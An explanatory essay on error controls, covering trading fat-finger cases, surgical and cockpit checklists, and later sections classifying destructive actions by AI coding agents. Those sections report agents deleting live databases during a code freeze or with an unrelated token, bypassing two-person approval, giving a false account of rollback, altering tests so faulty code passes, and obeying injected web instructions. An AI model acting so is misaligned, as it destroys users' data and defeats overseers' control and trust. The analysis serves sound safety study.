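On 8 December 2005 a client asked Mizuho Securities, a Japanese brokerage, to sell one share in J-Com for ¥610,000. J-Com was a staffing company on its first day of trading. A Mizuho employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. The Japan Times' *Mizuho Securities mars J-Com's market debut* (2005) reports that the order was for more than 41 times as many shares as existed.

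The employee ignored a warning that flashed on the screen. A company spokesman explained that the warning "shows up from time to time", according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005). The employee noticed the error after one minute and 25 seconds and tried three times to cancel the order, then tried again through another system, but every attempt failed.

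A limit on total order value, the control that Citigroup lacked, might not have caught this mistake. At the entered price of ¥1, the 610,000 shares were worth ¥610,000, the same as the sale the client wanted. The limit would have worked only if the computer had valued the shares at the market price. Buyers were bidding ¥672,000 a share, which made the order worth about ¥410 billion.

A price band would normally stop a sale at ¥1, but the exchange based the band on a new stock's first price, and J-Com had no first price until this order created one. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors and Concerned Parties* explains that the exchange then set the band at ¥100,000 above and below the first price of ¥672,000. Its computer treated the unsold shares as if Mizuho had offered them for ¥572,000, the lowest price allowed, and went on selling them. The band therefore set a minimum price without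 limiting how many shares were sold. A fault in the way the computer handled these repriced orders also prevented Mizuho from cancelling, though the exchange had at first wrongly blamed Mizuho for filling in the cancellation incorrectly.

A limit on the number of shares, such as the number the company had issued, would have caught the error whatever the price. Traders in Japan had already swapped price and quantity at least twice, in 2001. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that UBS Warburg offered 610,000 shares in the advertising company Dentsu for ¥16 each, when it meant to sell 16 shares for ¥610,000. A month later Deutsche Securities made the same mistake, but the market closed before the exchange processed the order. As at Citigroup, the form would accept almost any number in either field.

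### Bitcoin instead of won at Bithumb

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a similar error with units on 6 February 2026. It had planned to give customers small promotional rewards, starting at 2,000 won (about $1.40). Reuters reports that it instead gave away 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion, and that, according to media reports, winners received 2,000 bitcoins or more each.

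According to Financial News' *Bithumb races to contain ‘Bitcoin misallocation’ fallout with 100 billion won fund* (2026), Bithumb noticed the error after about 20 minutes and began blocking withdrawals. Within 35 minutes of the payout, it had restricted the accounts of all 695 affected customers. By then they had sold 1,786 of the bitcoins, which pushed the price on the exchange down sharply. Bithumb took back the rest, 99.7 percent of the total, and recovered about 93 percent of what customers had sold.

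South Korea's Financial Services Commission then inspected the country's five main exchanges. Its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that most of them had weak controls over payments that staff entered by hand, such as rewards. Three of the five checked only once a day whether the balances in customers' accounts matched the coins the exchange held. The commission said it would require this check every five minutes, with criteria for automatically halting transactions if the gap was large. It would also require a hard block on any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan, a check by another person, and more approvals for larger sums.

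A comparison every five minutes would have saved time at Bithumb, even though it would have revealed the error only after the payment. The block on the wrong unit would have prevented the payout, unless staff had made the same error in the plan.

| Case | What went wrong | Time to notice | Attempt to undo it | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | Value typed in the quantity field | About 10 minutes | Order cancelled after 14 minutes | $48 million |
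| Mizuho, 2005 | Price and quantity swapped | 85 seconds | Cancellation failed | ¥27 billion ($225 million) |
| Bithumb, 2026 | Bitcoin paid instead of won | About 20 minutes | 99.7 percent recovered before anyone sold it | About 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation |

The Mizuho figure comes from Euromoney's *Equity round-up* and covers losses up to when that article was written. The Bithumb figure comes from Lee (2026), *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

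The losses depended less on how quickly someone noticed the error than on how much could still be undone by then. Mizuho's employee noticed fastest, but Mizuho lost the most because buyers took the shares immediately and the brokerage had to buy them back with its own money. Bithumb was slowest to notice, but it could reverse the entries because nearly all of the bitcoins were still in accounts it controlled.

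### What the rules require

European Union law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have five pre-trade controls: price bands, a maximum value for each order, a maximum number of shares for each order, a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange, and a limit on how often an algorithm can repeat a trade automatically. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, sets out how supervisors should interpret these duties. The briefing is not binding, but it is much more specific about hard and soft blocks than the law is.

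Hard blocks are compulsory. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, even if it delays the order. Firms must apply their limits to the original order as well as to the pieces, so that traders cannot get round a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. An AI agent could similarly get round a limit on deletions by deleting a large folder one file at a time. Any change to a hard block should also involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. At Citigroup, traders using a different system had changed one of its limits about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

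Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. It suggests that traders should have to do something active to override one, such as re-entering the order details, much like the retyping prompt in Adelman's hospital trial. Retyping might have helped at Citigroup if the trader had used the right field the second time and the system had compared the two entries. It would have helped less if the trader had copied the first entry.

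None of the five controls is a limit on a whole basket, so a firm could have all five and still lack what the British regulators called the primary protection against this kind of error. The regulators could still fine Citigroup because British rules also include a general duty to have effective systems that prevent erroneous orders. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority.

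In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, from 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. The limits over a short period could cover a basket, but the rule lets each firm set the amounts. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, expects firms to match their limits to their business and to document any changes they make during the day, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

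In 2024, after the May 2022 crash, European supervisors reviewed how firms apply the EU rules. They found that most firms had the controls, but that practice varied and was not always robust. The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) reports that compliance staff at some firms seemed to have no role in the controls, and that risk managers at one firm had none either. Those firms left the limits and alerts to traders, who have the most reason to find them a nuisance.

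The detailed EU requirements cover only algorithmic trading, although ESMA still expects some protection against erroneous orders in other trading. This is an odd gap, because people make fat-finger errors by hand. Citigroup's order fell under the British algorithmic trading rules because the trader sent it to an algorithm to execute.

### How often traders make these errors

No regulator seems to publish a rate of fat-finger errors per order. The known cases are mostly those that moved a market or cost a firm a lot of money, and newspapers don't report the errors that a hard block stops.

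The Prudential Regulation Authority describes four trading incidents at Citigroup's London brokerage between 2018 and 2022, and only the last, in 2022, began with a typing error. In 2018 staff bought two million shares for a client without making the matching sale, partly because their screen did not show that the two orders belonged together. In 2020 a software update applied price limits to the wrong orders. In 2021 a bug disabled a check for duplicates, and the firm generated more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The regulator chose these incidents to illustrate weak controls, and four are too few to show how common each cause is, but they show that limits have to catch software faults as well as typing errors.

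Firms could estimate an error rate from their own records, much as Adelman's group did for wrong-patient orders. They could count the orders that a trader cancels soon after overriding a warning and then re-enters at a different size. This would miss errors that nobody noticed, but it would include many small ones that never reach a regulator. Someone would also have to review the overrides. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was checking whether traders in Europe had good reasons for overriding soft blocks in the order system. The same system displayed the 711 warnings 21 months later.

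## What checklists prevent in surgery, aviation and computer operations

A trading limit works because a computer can compare an order with a number. A computer can't as easily notice that a surgical team has forgotten the antibiotics, so hospitals ask staff to go through a list. Pilots do the same before take-off. A checklist names steps that people might forget. It also makes them pause before an action they can't undo, and can make team members tell each other what they know.

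The World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. Surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists go through some items aloud before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. For one item, the team checks whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. For another, the surgeon tells the team how much blood the patient may lose.

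### Types of checklist

With a read-and-do list, one person reads an item and someone carries it out before they move on to the next. People using a confirmation list do the work from memory in a fixed order, then use the list to confirm the most important steps. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) explains that airlines mostly use confirmation lists for routine flying and read-and-do lists for emergencies, which pilots face much less often.

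A confirmation list gives pilots two chances to get a step right, first when they do the steps and again when they check them against the list. Suppose a pilot forgets a step once in 100 flights, and the list catches nine out of ten of these omissions. The step is missed on only one flight in 1,000. A pilot who skips the first pass and works straight from the list loses one of these chances, and also misses any steps that aren't on the list. At one airline, pilots preparing to land were supposed to scan the instruments for signs of failure, but the list did not mention the scan.

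### Trials of the surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the WHO checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India and Canada. The study compared patients operated on before the hospitals introduced the checklist with patients operated on afterwards. The rate of major complications fell by about a third, and the death rate fell by almost half.

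Many hospitals adopted the list within a few years. In Ontario, the health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all soon had one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

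Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had yet shown that the list works. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) then reported a randomised trial from two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the list in random order, three to four weeks apart, which is called a stepped-wedge design. The trial compared operations before and after each start.

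| Study | Operations without and with the list | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0 to 7.0 percent | 1.5 to 0.8 percent |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86 to 3.82 percent | 0.71 to 0.65 percent |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9 to 12.4 percent | 1.6 to 1.0 percent |

The fall in complications in Norway is much too large to be due to chance, but the fall in deaths could be. The figure for deaths also leaves out operations where the team didn't complete the list. The Norwegian study counted minor complications, which partly explains why its complication rates are so high.

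### Why the surgical studies disagree

Haynes and colleagues kept their before-and-after study to less than a year to limit the effect of other changes on the results. The Ontario study also compared results before and after the checklist was introduced. Surgical results tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was, so the weakness of the design can't explain why Ontario saw so little change.

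People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. This is called the Hawthorne effect, and it could help to explain why complications fell so much in the first study. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the staff knew about the project either way.

Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. Six of the Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant results among 101 hospitals. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

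Another explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the list. Their hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, in which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such self-reported figures. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the list in only 39 percent of operations after it became compulsory. Patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die, but much of that difference probably reflects how ill the patients were, since teams have less time for a list when they are rushing to save someone's life.

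The Norwegian figures allow a rough check on how much the completed list itself contributed. Teams completed every part of it in 2,263 of the 3,083 operations, and 11.5 percent of those had complications. For all 3,083, the rate was 12.4 percent. The other 820 operations must therefore have had about this many complications:

(3,083 × 0.124) − (2,263 × 0.115) ≈ 122, or 15 percent of 820

That is higher than the rate with a completed list but well below the 19.9 percent before the change. Something besides completing the list, such as better teamwork or a different mix of patients, seems to have lowered the rate. Orthopaedic operations, for example, made up 33 percent of operations before the change and 55 percent of those with a completed list. After adjusting for such differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were about half as high with a completed list.

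In the WHO study, researchers introduced the checklist, but they also told each hospital where its care was weak, helped to train the staff and visited every site. Three hospitals changed where patients received their antibiotics, because delays were common on the wards. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of education programme, but the province required no formal team training.

Results from two hospitals in the WHO study suggest different ways the programme may have worked. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, as we would expect if the checklist mainly reminds people of a step they often leave out. At the other, 94 percent of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and this did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent.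 Better communication could be the reason, but so could the Hawthorne effect or chance.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because about 60 percent had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations. The researchers took complications from administrative records, which miss some complications. These records are more reliable for deaths, and the confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher. This rules out a fall like the one in the WHO study but does not rule out a modest benefit. A response published by Longwoods criticised the Ontario study's methods and warned that its publication could do patients a disservice. One of the response's authors had helped to introduce the list across Canada.

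Later reviews draw on much the same studies. *Safety of surgery*, which assessed the quality of such reviews, began with 28 articles from a search in May 2023 and kept three. It rejected four of the others because they covered checklists other than the WHO's, so an average for "surgical checklists" may combine results from several different lists. In their review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) point out that acceptance of the WHO list is still limited in developing countries. Those countries may have the most to gain from it. In the WHO study, the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the hospitals in poorer countries, while the fall in richer countries, from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, could be due to chance.

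The surgical checklist probably prevents complications when teams would otherwise often miss important steps and when they go through the items properly. Simply ordering hospitals to use it seems to achieve much less.

### Checklists for emergencies

A surgical team may go years without seeing a particular emergency, such as a severe allergic reaction during an operation, so its members get little practice at handling it. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested whether checklists help in these cases. Seventeen operating-room teams handled 106 emergencies in a simulated operating room. Each team had crisis checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory for the rest.

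The teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with the checklists and 23 percent without them, and every team did better with them. Hoffman, in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, describes the checklists as cards that gave the right actions and drug doses, with a section headed "Have we considered?" to prompt the team to think of other causes. One team working from memory took more than ten minutes to speed up a slow heartbeat with a pacing device because its setting was too low.

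This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after study because the emergencies each team handled with the checklists were chosen at random. But the trial measured missed steps, with no real patients at risk. Few surgeons volunteered, so other people played their part. The researchers also presumably chose emergencies that the checklists covered.

In a real emergency, a team has to recognise what is happening before it can pick the right checklist. The crew of a Helios Airways flight failed to do this in August 2005. Someone had left the cabin pressure control on its manual setting, and according to Dismukes and Berman, the pilots missed this in their preparations and on two routine checklists. When an alarm sounded because the cabin air was too thin, they apparently mistook it for a different warning. They kept climbing until they passed out, and all 121 people on board died.

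### How pilots skip items or answer without looking

Routine checklists have a different weakness in that people know them too well. Between 2005 and 2008, Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the written procedures. He recorded 194 involving checklists, about three per flight.

| What the crew did | Times |
|---|---|
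| Used a confirmation list as a read-and-do list | 48 |
| Answered without looking first, or said an item was set when it was not | 43 |
| Left out an item or did it wrongly or incompletely | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for the list | 13 |

In one case, a captain answered "On" when the item was off. In another, a first officer confirmed settings on the panel above his head without looking up from the checklist card. Pilots can easily form the habit of answering without looking, because they have usually just set the switch and remember doing so, and the answer is right on nearly every flight.

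Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews departed from procedure at well under 1 percent of opportunities. At one airline, the checklists for a flight had 197 challenges and responses, and each could go wrong in several ways. Some of the departures may have been sensible. But Berman could judge where pilots were looking only from the direction of their heads, so he may have missed some who faced the right instrument without reading it.

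Crews corrected only 28 of the 194 departures from checklist procedure. They noticed ten of the 13 cases in which nobody had called for a list, but corrected only one of the 48 in which a pilot used a confirmation list as a read-and-do list. Challenging a colleague over something that seems harmless may be awkward, especially for a first officer. First officers monitoring a captain's flying pointed out 12 percent of the captain's departures of all kinds, while captains in the same role pointed out 28 percent of the first officer's.

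Some crews followed checklists much more closely than others. About half of the flights had no more than two deviations from checklists, while the rest had between three and 13. Crews that deviated more before take-off also tended to deviate more afterwards, so part of the difference seems to come from crews' habits. Shortcuts rarely have consequences that would discourage crews from taking them. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent of all deviations had no visible effect.

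A pilot who answers a checklist without looking says the same words as one who looks, and an AI agent can likewise report that it completed a list without doing the checks. A record of completed checklists, like the one Ontario's hospitals kept, therefore can't show whether the checks were done.

### A take-off without flaps at Madrid

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted. These wing panels extend to give more lift at low speed. The aircraft stalled, as its wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the ground 14 seconds after leaving the runway. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died.

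The official report, CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), comes from Spain's accident investigation commission. It describes how the crew had already taxied out once that day, with the flaps correctly extended to 11 degrees. They turned back because a temperature probe was overheating. Technicians disconnected the probe's heater, and the crew set out again more than an hour late. This time the flaps stayed at 0 degrees, and the crew missed four chances to correct the error:

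1. After starting the engines, they did not move the lever that extends the flaps.
2. The checklist for that stage included the flaps. Just as the first officer reached that item, the captain asked him to request permission to taxi, and they skipped it.
3. While taxiing, they left the flaps out of the take-off briefing, the last item on the next list.
4. Just before take-off, the first officer read out the final items, including the words "eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed". Nobody compared them with the instruments, which showed that the flaps were not set.

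The aircraft also had an alarm for this error, but it did not sound. CIAIAC could not reliably establish why.

The crew had been interrupted, were running late and had already prepared the same aircraft for take-off once that day. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because colleagues described the captain as disciplined and meticulous, and as the kind of pilot who always asked for the flaps. In Reason's terms, forgetting the flaps was a lapse. The second step shows that an interruption can also make people forget an item on the checklist meant to catch the lapse. The fourth step suggests that the first officer was reciting the numbers he expected, as pilots on Berman's flights also did.

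All four checks depended on the same two people on the same hurried afternoon, so they gave weaker protection than four independent checks would. Crews could start a list again from the top after an interruption. Dismukes and Berman also suggest that airlines find and redesign the points in their procedures where interruptions are common and pilots have to remember a postponed task.

Madrid was not the only accident of this kind. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that in five of 27 major American airline accidents caused mainly by crew error, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch it. We can't tell from this how often checklists fail, because flights on which the checklist catches the error don't appear in accident records.

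### Runbooks and pre-change checklists

A runbook is a written procedure for a computer task, such as restoring a database from a backup. Most runbooks are read-and-do lists. Before a risky change, some teams also use a confirmation list, for example to check that the backup works and that they know how to undo the change.

The evidence for these lists is indirect, because the operator studies by Oppenheimer and colleagues and by Nagaraja and colleagues did not compare people with and without such a list. Most of Nagaraja's volunteers who added a server made errors despite having written instructions, but they might have made more without them. A list of what to do also doesn't necessarily warn people about what to avoid, such as shutting down both web servers at once.

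Companies' accounts of incidents mostly show where written procedures fall short. Amazon's established procedure didn't stop an operator from entering the wrong input, and GitLab's instructions didn't explain why the copying tool showed no output. Checking the logs before deleting credentials would have prevented Cloudflare's outage, but the company added that step in response to the outage.

A company could test a pre-change checklist the way the Norwegian hospitals did, by introducing it to one team at a time in random order and counting the changes that go wrong. If 1 percent of changes go wrong without the list and the list halves that rate, the company would need about 4,700 changes with the list and 4,700 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if results varied a lot between teams.

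Computer operations have an advantage over surgery because software can check many of the checklist items itself. It can read the server's name and the age of the last backup, and stop if either is wrong. Some aircraft already have electronic checklists that sense whether a switch is in the right position, so a pilot can't complete those items just by giving the expected answer.

### Which errors a checklist catches

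In the earlier example, an administrator has to delete a retired customer database while another server holds a live one with the same name. A pre-change checklist might contain four questions. Which server does this window show? Does a recent backup exist? Has any program used the database in the past ninety days? Who approved the deletion?

| Error | Would the list catch it? |
|---|---|
| Slip: the command is in the wrong window | Yes, if the administrator reads the name on the screen instead of answering from memory |
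| Lapse: the administrator forgot the backup | Probably, because the list asks about it directly |
| Rule-based mistake: a yearly tax report still uses the database | No, because the list contains the same ninety-day rule |
| Knowledge-based mistake: deleting the database also erases the backup | No, because the backup does exist when the administrator answers |
| Violation: nobody approved the deletion | Only if the administrator answers honestly and then stops |

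The list works best against the lapse, because nothing alerts people to a step they have forgotten. Surgery offers similar evidence, since staff knew to give antibiotics on time but often didn't. The list doesn't catch the two mistakes because its writer had the same wrong rule as the administrator, or had not foreseen the danger. The writer could ask about the past year instead, and whether the backup would survive the deletion, but only after learning of both problems.

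An organisation can learn about such problems from its own accidents and those of others. But if it adds a checklist item after every accident, the list gets longer, and people have more reason to answer without looking. It could use software to check the items that a computer can verify, and keep the spoken list for questions that require judgment. Some of these questions can help even with dangers nobody has written down. When surgeons tell the team which steps worry them, a nurse who knows something they don't has a chance to mention it.

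## Destructive actions by coding agents, sorted by type of error

The administrator with the retired customer database is an invented example, but coding agents have made several of the same errors on real systems. These agents write software, often with the same access to files and servers as their users.

Reason's categories depend on what someone intended, and nobody can observe an intention in a language model. An investigator can instead compare the instructions the model received, the text it generated before the command, and the command itself. This gives each category a workable meaning:

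- In a slip, the command does something other than what the model's own text said it would do.
- In a lapse, an instruction or fact has dropped out of the text the model receives at each step (its context), or the model leaves out a step it had planned.
- In a mistake, the command matches the plan, but the plan rests on a false assumption or on a rule that doesn't apply.
- In a violation, the command breaks an instruction that was in the context at the time.

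People often ask an agent why it ran a destructive command, but its answer is weak evidence of the cause. The model generates that answer from the conversation so far, which by then usually includes an angry question from the user. Text the agent wrote before running the command is better evidence, although even that may not reflect what produced the command.

### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

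In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's platform turns plain-language descriptions into working software. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code.

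Replit's agent ran destructive commands after queries to the database came back empty. An administrator who saw this cue would have good reason to find out what had happened to the data. The agent may have treated the database as a faulty test copy. At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database" (Fortune, 2025).

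The deletion seems best classed as a violation, because the freeze ruled out any change, even to a test copy. But it could also have been a lapse. SaaStr had put more than 100 hours into the app, and when a session grows too long for the model's context, a harness may replace the older parts with a summary that leaves out instructions. We would need to see the agent's context at the time of the deletion to tell which it was, and nobody seems to have published it.

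When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. It also said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that the app could not be rolled back to an earlier state. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Because the agent was wrong about the rollback, its claim to have panicked, which Lemkin couldn't check, deserves little weight.

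### DataTalks.Club: the wrong list of what to destroy

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Terraform, which builds cloud systems from a written description. Terraform lists everything it has built in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

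Grigorev already used Terraform to run the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. The agent advised him to keep the new website separate. He put it in the same setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The accident then developed in four steps:

1. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the course platform as if it did not exist and began to build everything again.
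2. Grigorev noticed that Terraform was creating far too many things and stopped it. He told the agent to work out which items were new duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
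4. The agent had been deleting duplicates one by one, but reported that it could not continue that way. It proposed `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them with Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let the command run.

The command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

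This was a rule-based mistake. Removing things with the tool that made them is usually a good rule, and it would have worked if the state file had listed only the duplicates. Here the rule was "strong but wrong" in Reason's sense, and it convinced an experienced engineer too. The command did what the agent had announced, so it was not a slip. It broke Grigorev's instruction to delete only the duplicates, but the agent's text shows that it planned to follow that instruction, so the action fits poorly as a violation. It partly fits as a lapse, because the agent itself had replaced the state file shortly before.

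Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing file started the trouble, but by itself it only produced duplicates. The data was lost after the old list was restored. That list was also the best cue, since the agent could have read it and seen that it included the course platform. Terraform can show what it is about to destroy and ask for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve command", which skips the confirmation.

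Grigorev could not find a usable backup in his AWS account. He paid for a higher level of support, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

### PocketOS: a credential found in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential did not match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

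To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the live database, and the backups the company relied on were stored with it.

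When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted the rules it had been given. One was never to guess. Another was not to run destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the wording of that rule did not cover deleting a storage volume, though a sensible person would apply it to this far more destructive action.

In the same answer, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is a plausible assumption for an agent working in staging, though the only evidence that the agent made it is an explanation written afterwards. The request gave little warning, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. But the agent could have looked up what the volume was for, and Railway's documentation warned that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. The missing permission was also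 a cue, because an action that requires a credential nobody gave the agent for the task is probably not part of the task.

The agent's errors fit two categories. It assumed the volume was used only for staging, a knowledge-based mistake about an unfamiliar storage system, much like that of the invented administrator who expected a backup to survive the deletion. It also used a token meant for something else to carry out a deletion nobody had requested, which is closer to a violation. The mistake explains the size of the loss, since the company would have lost only test data if the volume had really been staging-only. But if the agent had asked first, someone could have caught the mistake.

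*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, agrees with Crane about the command but not about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make clear which to choose. In either case, the token was a latent condition, already stored in a file before the command was run.

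Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

### A file named with a tilde, and an outage at Amazon

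None of these three cases was a slip. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a clearer example of a slip, in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but left the tilde unquoted. On Unix systems, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, which holds nearly all their personal files, so the command deleted that directory.

The plan was fine, but the command did not carry it out. A person who knows how the shell treats tildes but forgets the quotation marks makes the same slip. If the model's text had shown that it expected the unquoted command to remove only the file, this would be a knowledge-based mistake, which a reminder would do little to prevent, as in the Cloudflare case. Zhong and colleagues do not describe the model's text or say whether the user recovered the files.

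A short account of an incident can leave out the detail needed to classify the error. In 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro was fixing a bug when it took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) that the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems. "Bypassed" suggests a violation, but if the engineer's access allowed the change without approval, the agent may never have received the rule. The outage would then have come from a mistake about the repair and a latent condition in the permissions.

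### Causes in 290 public reports

To look for patterns, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Users had filed 205 of these as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

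Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

The study found that the model was a cause in 168 reports and the harness in 218. Many reports had several causes, so the counts below overlap. The percentages are out of the 168 reports where the model was a cause.

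| What the model did | Reports | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | 45 percent | Deleted files it should have archived |
| Went beyond the task's scope | 50 | 30 percent | Deleted all the project's code when asked to delete only files it had created |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | 23 percent | Acknowledged a rule, then broke it |
| Lost an instruction from its context | 28 | 17 percent | Dropped a rule when the harness shortened a long session |
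| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | 16 percent | Left the tilde unquoted |
| Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | 13 percent | Leaked secrets after reading a web page |

The fourth row is the closest in the table to a pure lapse. It differs from human forgetting because the instruction is no longer in the model's input, so Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve the problem. The harness would have to keep the instruction in the context or enforce it another way.

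The last row does not fit Reason's scheme. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page is like an employee who falls for a scam.

The actions in the first two rows are mostly mistakes, but some may be violations. An agent that deletes a whole project after being told to delete only its own files commits a violation if it could tell which files were its own. The wrong goals that Zhong and colleagues list also include changing a test so that faulty code passes, but a programmer who did this would probably know it was wrong.

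Among the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, the most common damage was overwriting files (44 percent), followed by deleting them (39 percent) and leaking secrets (17 percent). An overwritten file still appears in its folder, so users may be slower to notice the loss. In the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40 percent of the harm was at least partly permanent. The data lost in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents could be recovered, in the last two cases because the hosting company could still reach data that its customer could not.

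### Why public reports cannot give an error rate

Zhong and colleagues' counts show which causes appear in reports, but not how often agents destroy things, because nobody has counted the commands that did no harm. If agents ran a billion commands during the study period, the 158 confirmed incidents would be about one in six million commands. If only one harmed user in a thousand reported it publicly, the true rate would be about one in 6,000.

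As with trading errors, the most damaging failures are the most likely to become public. Programmers also report failures on GitHub, while other users may just stop using the product.

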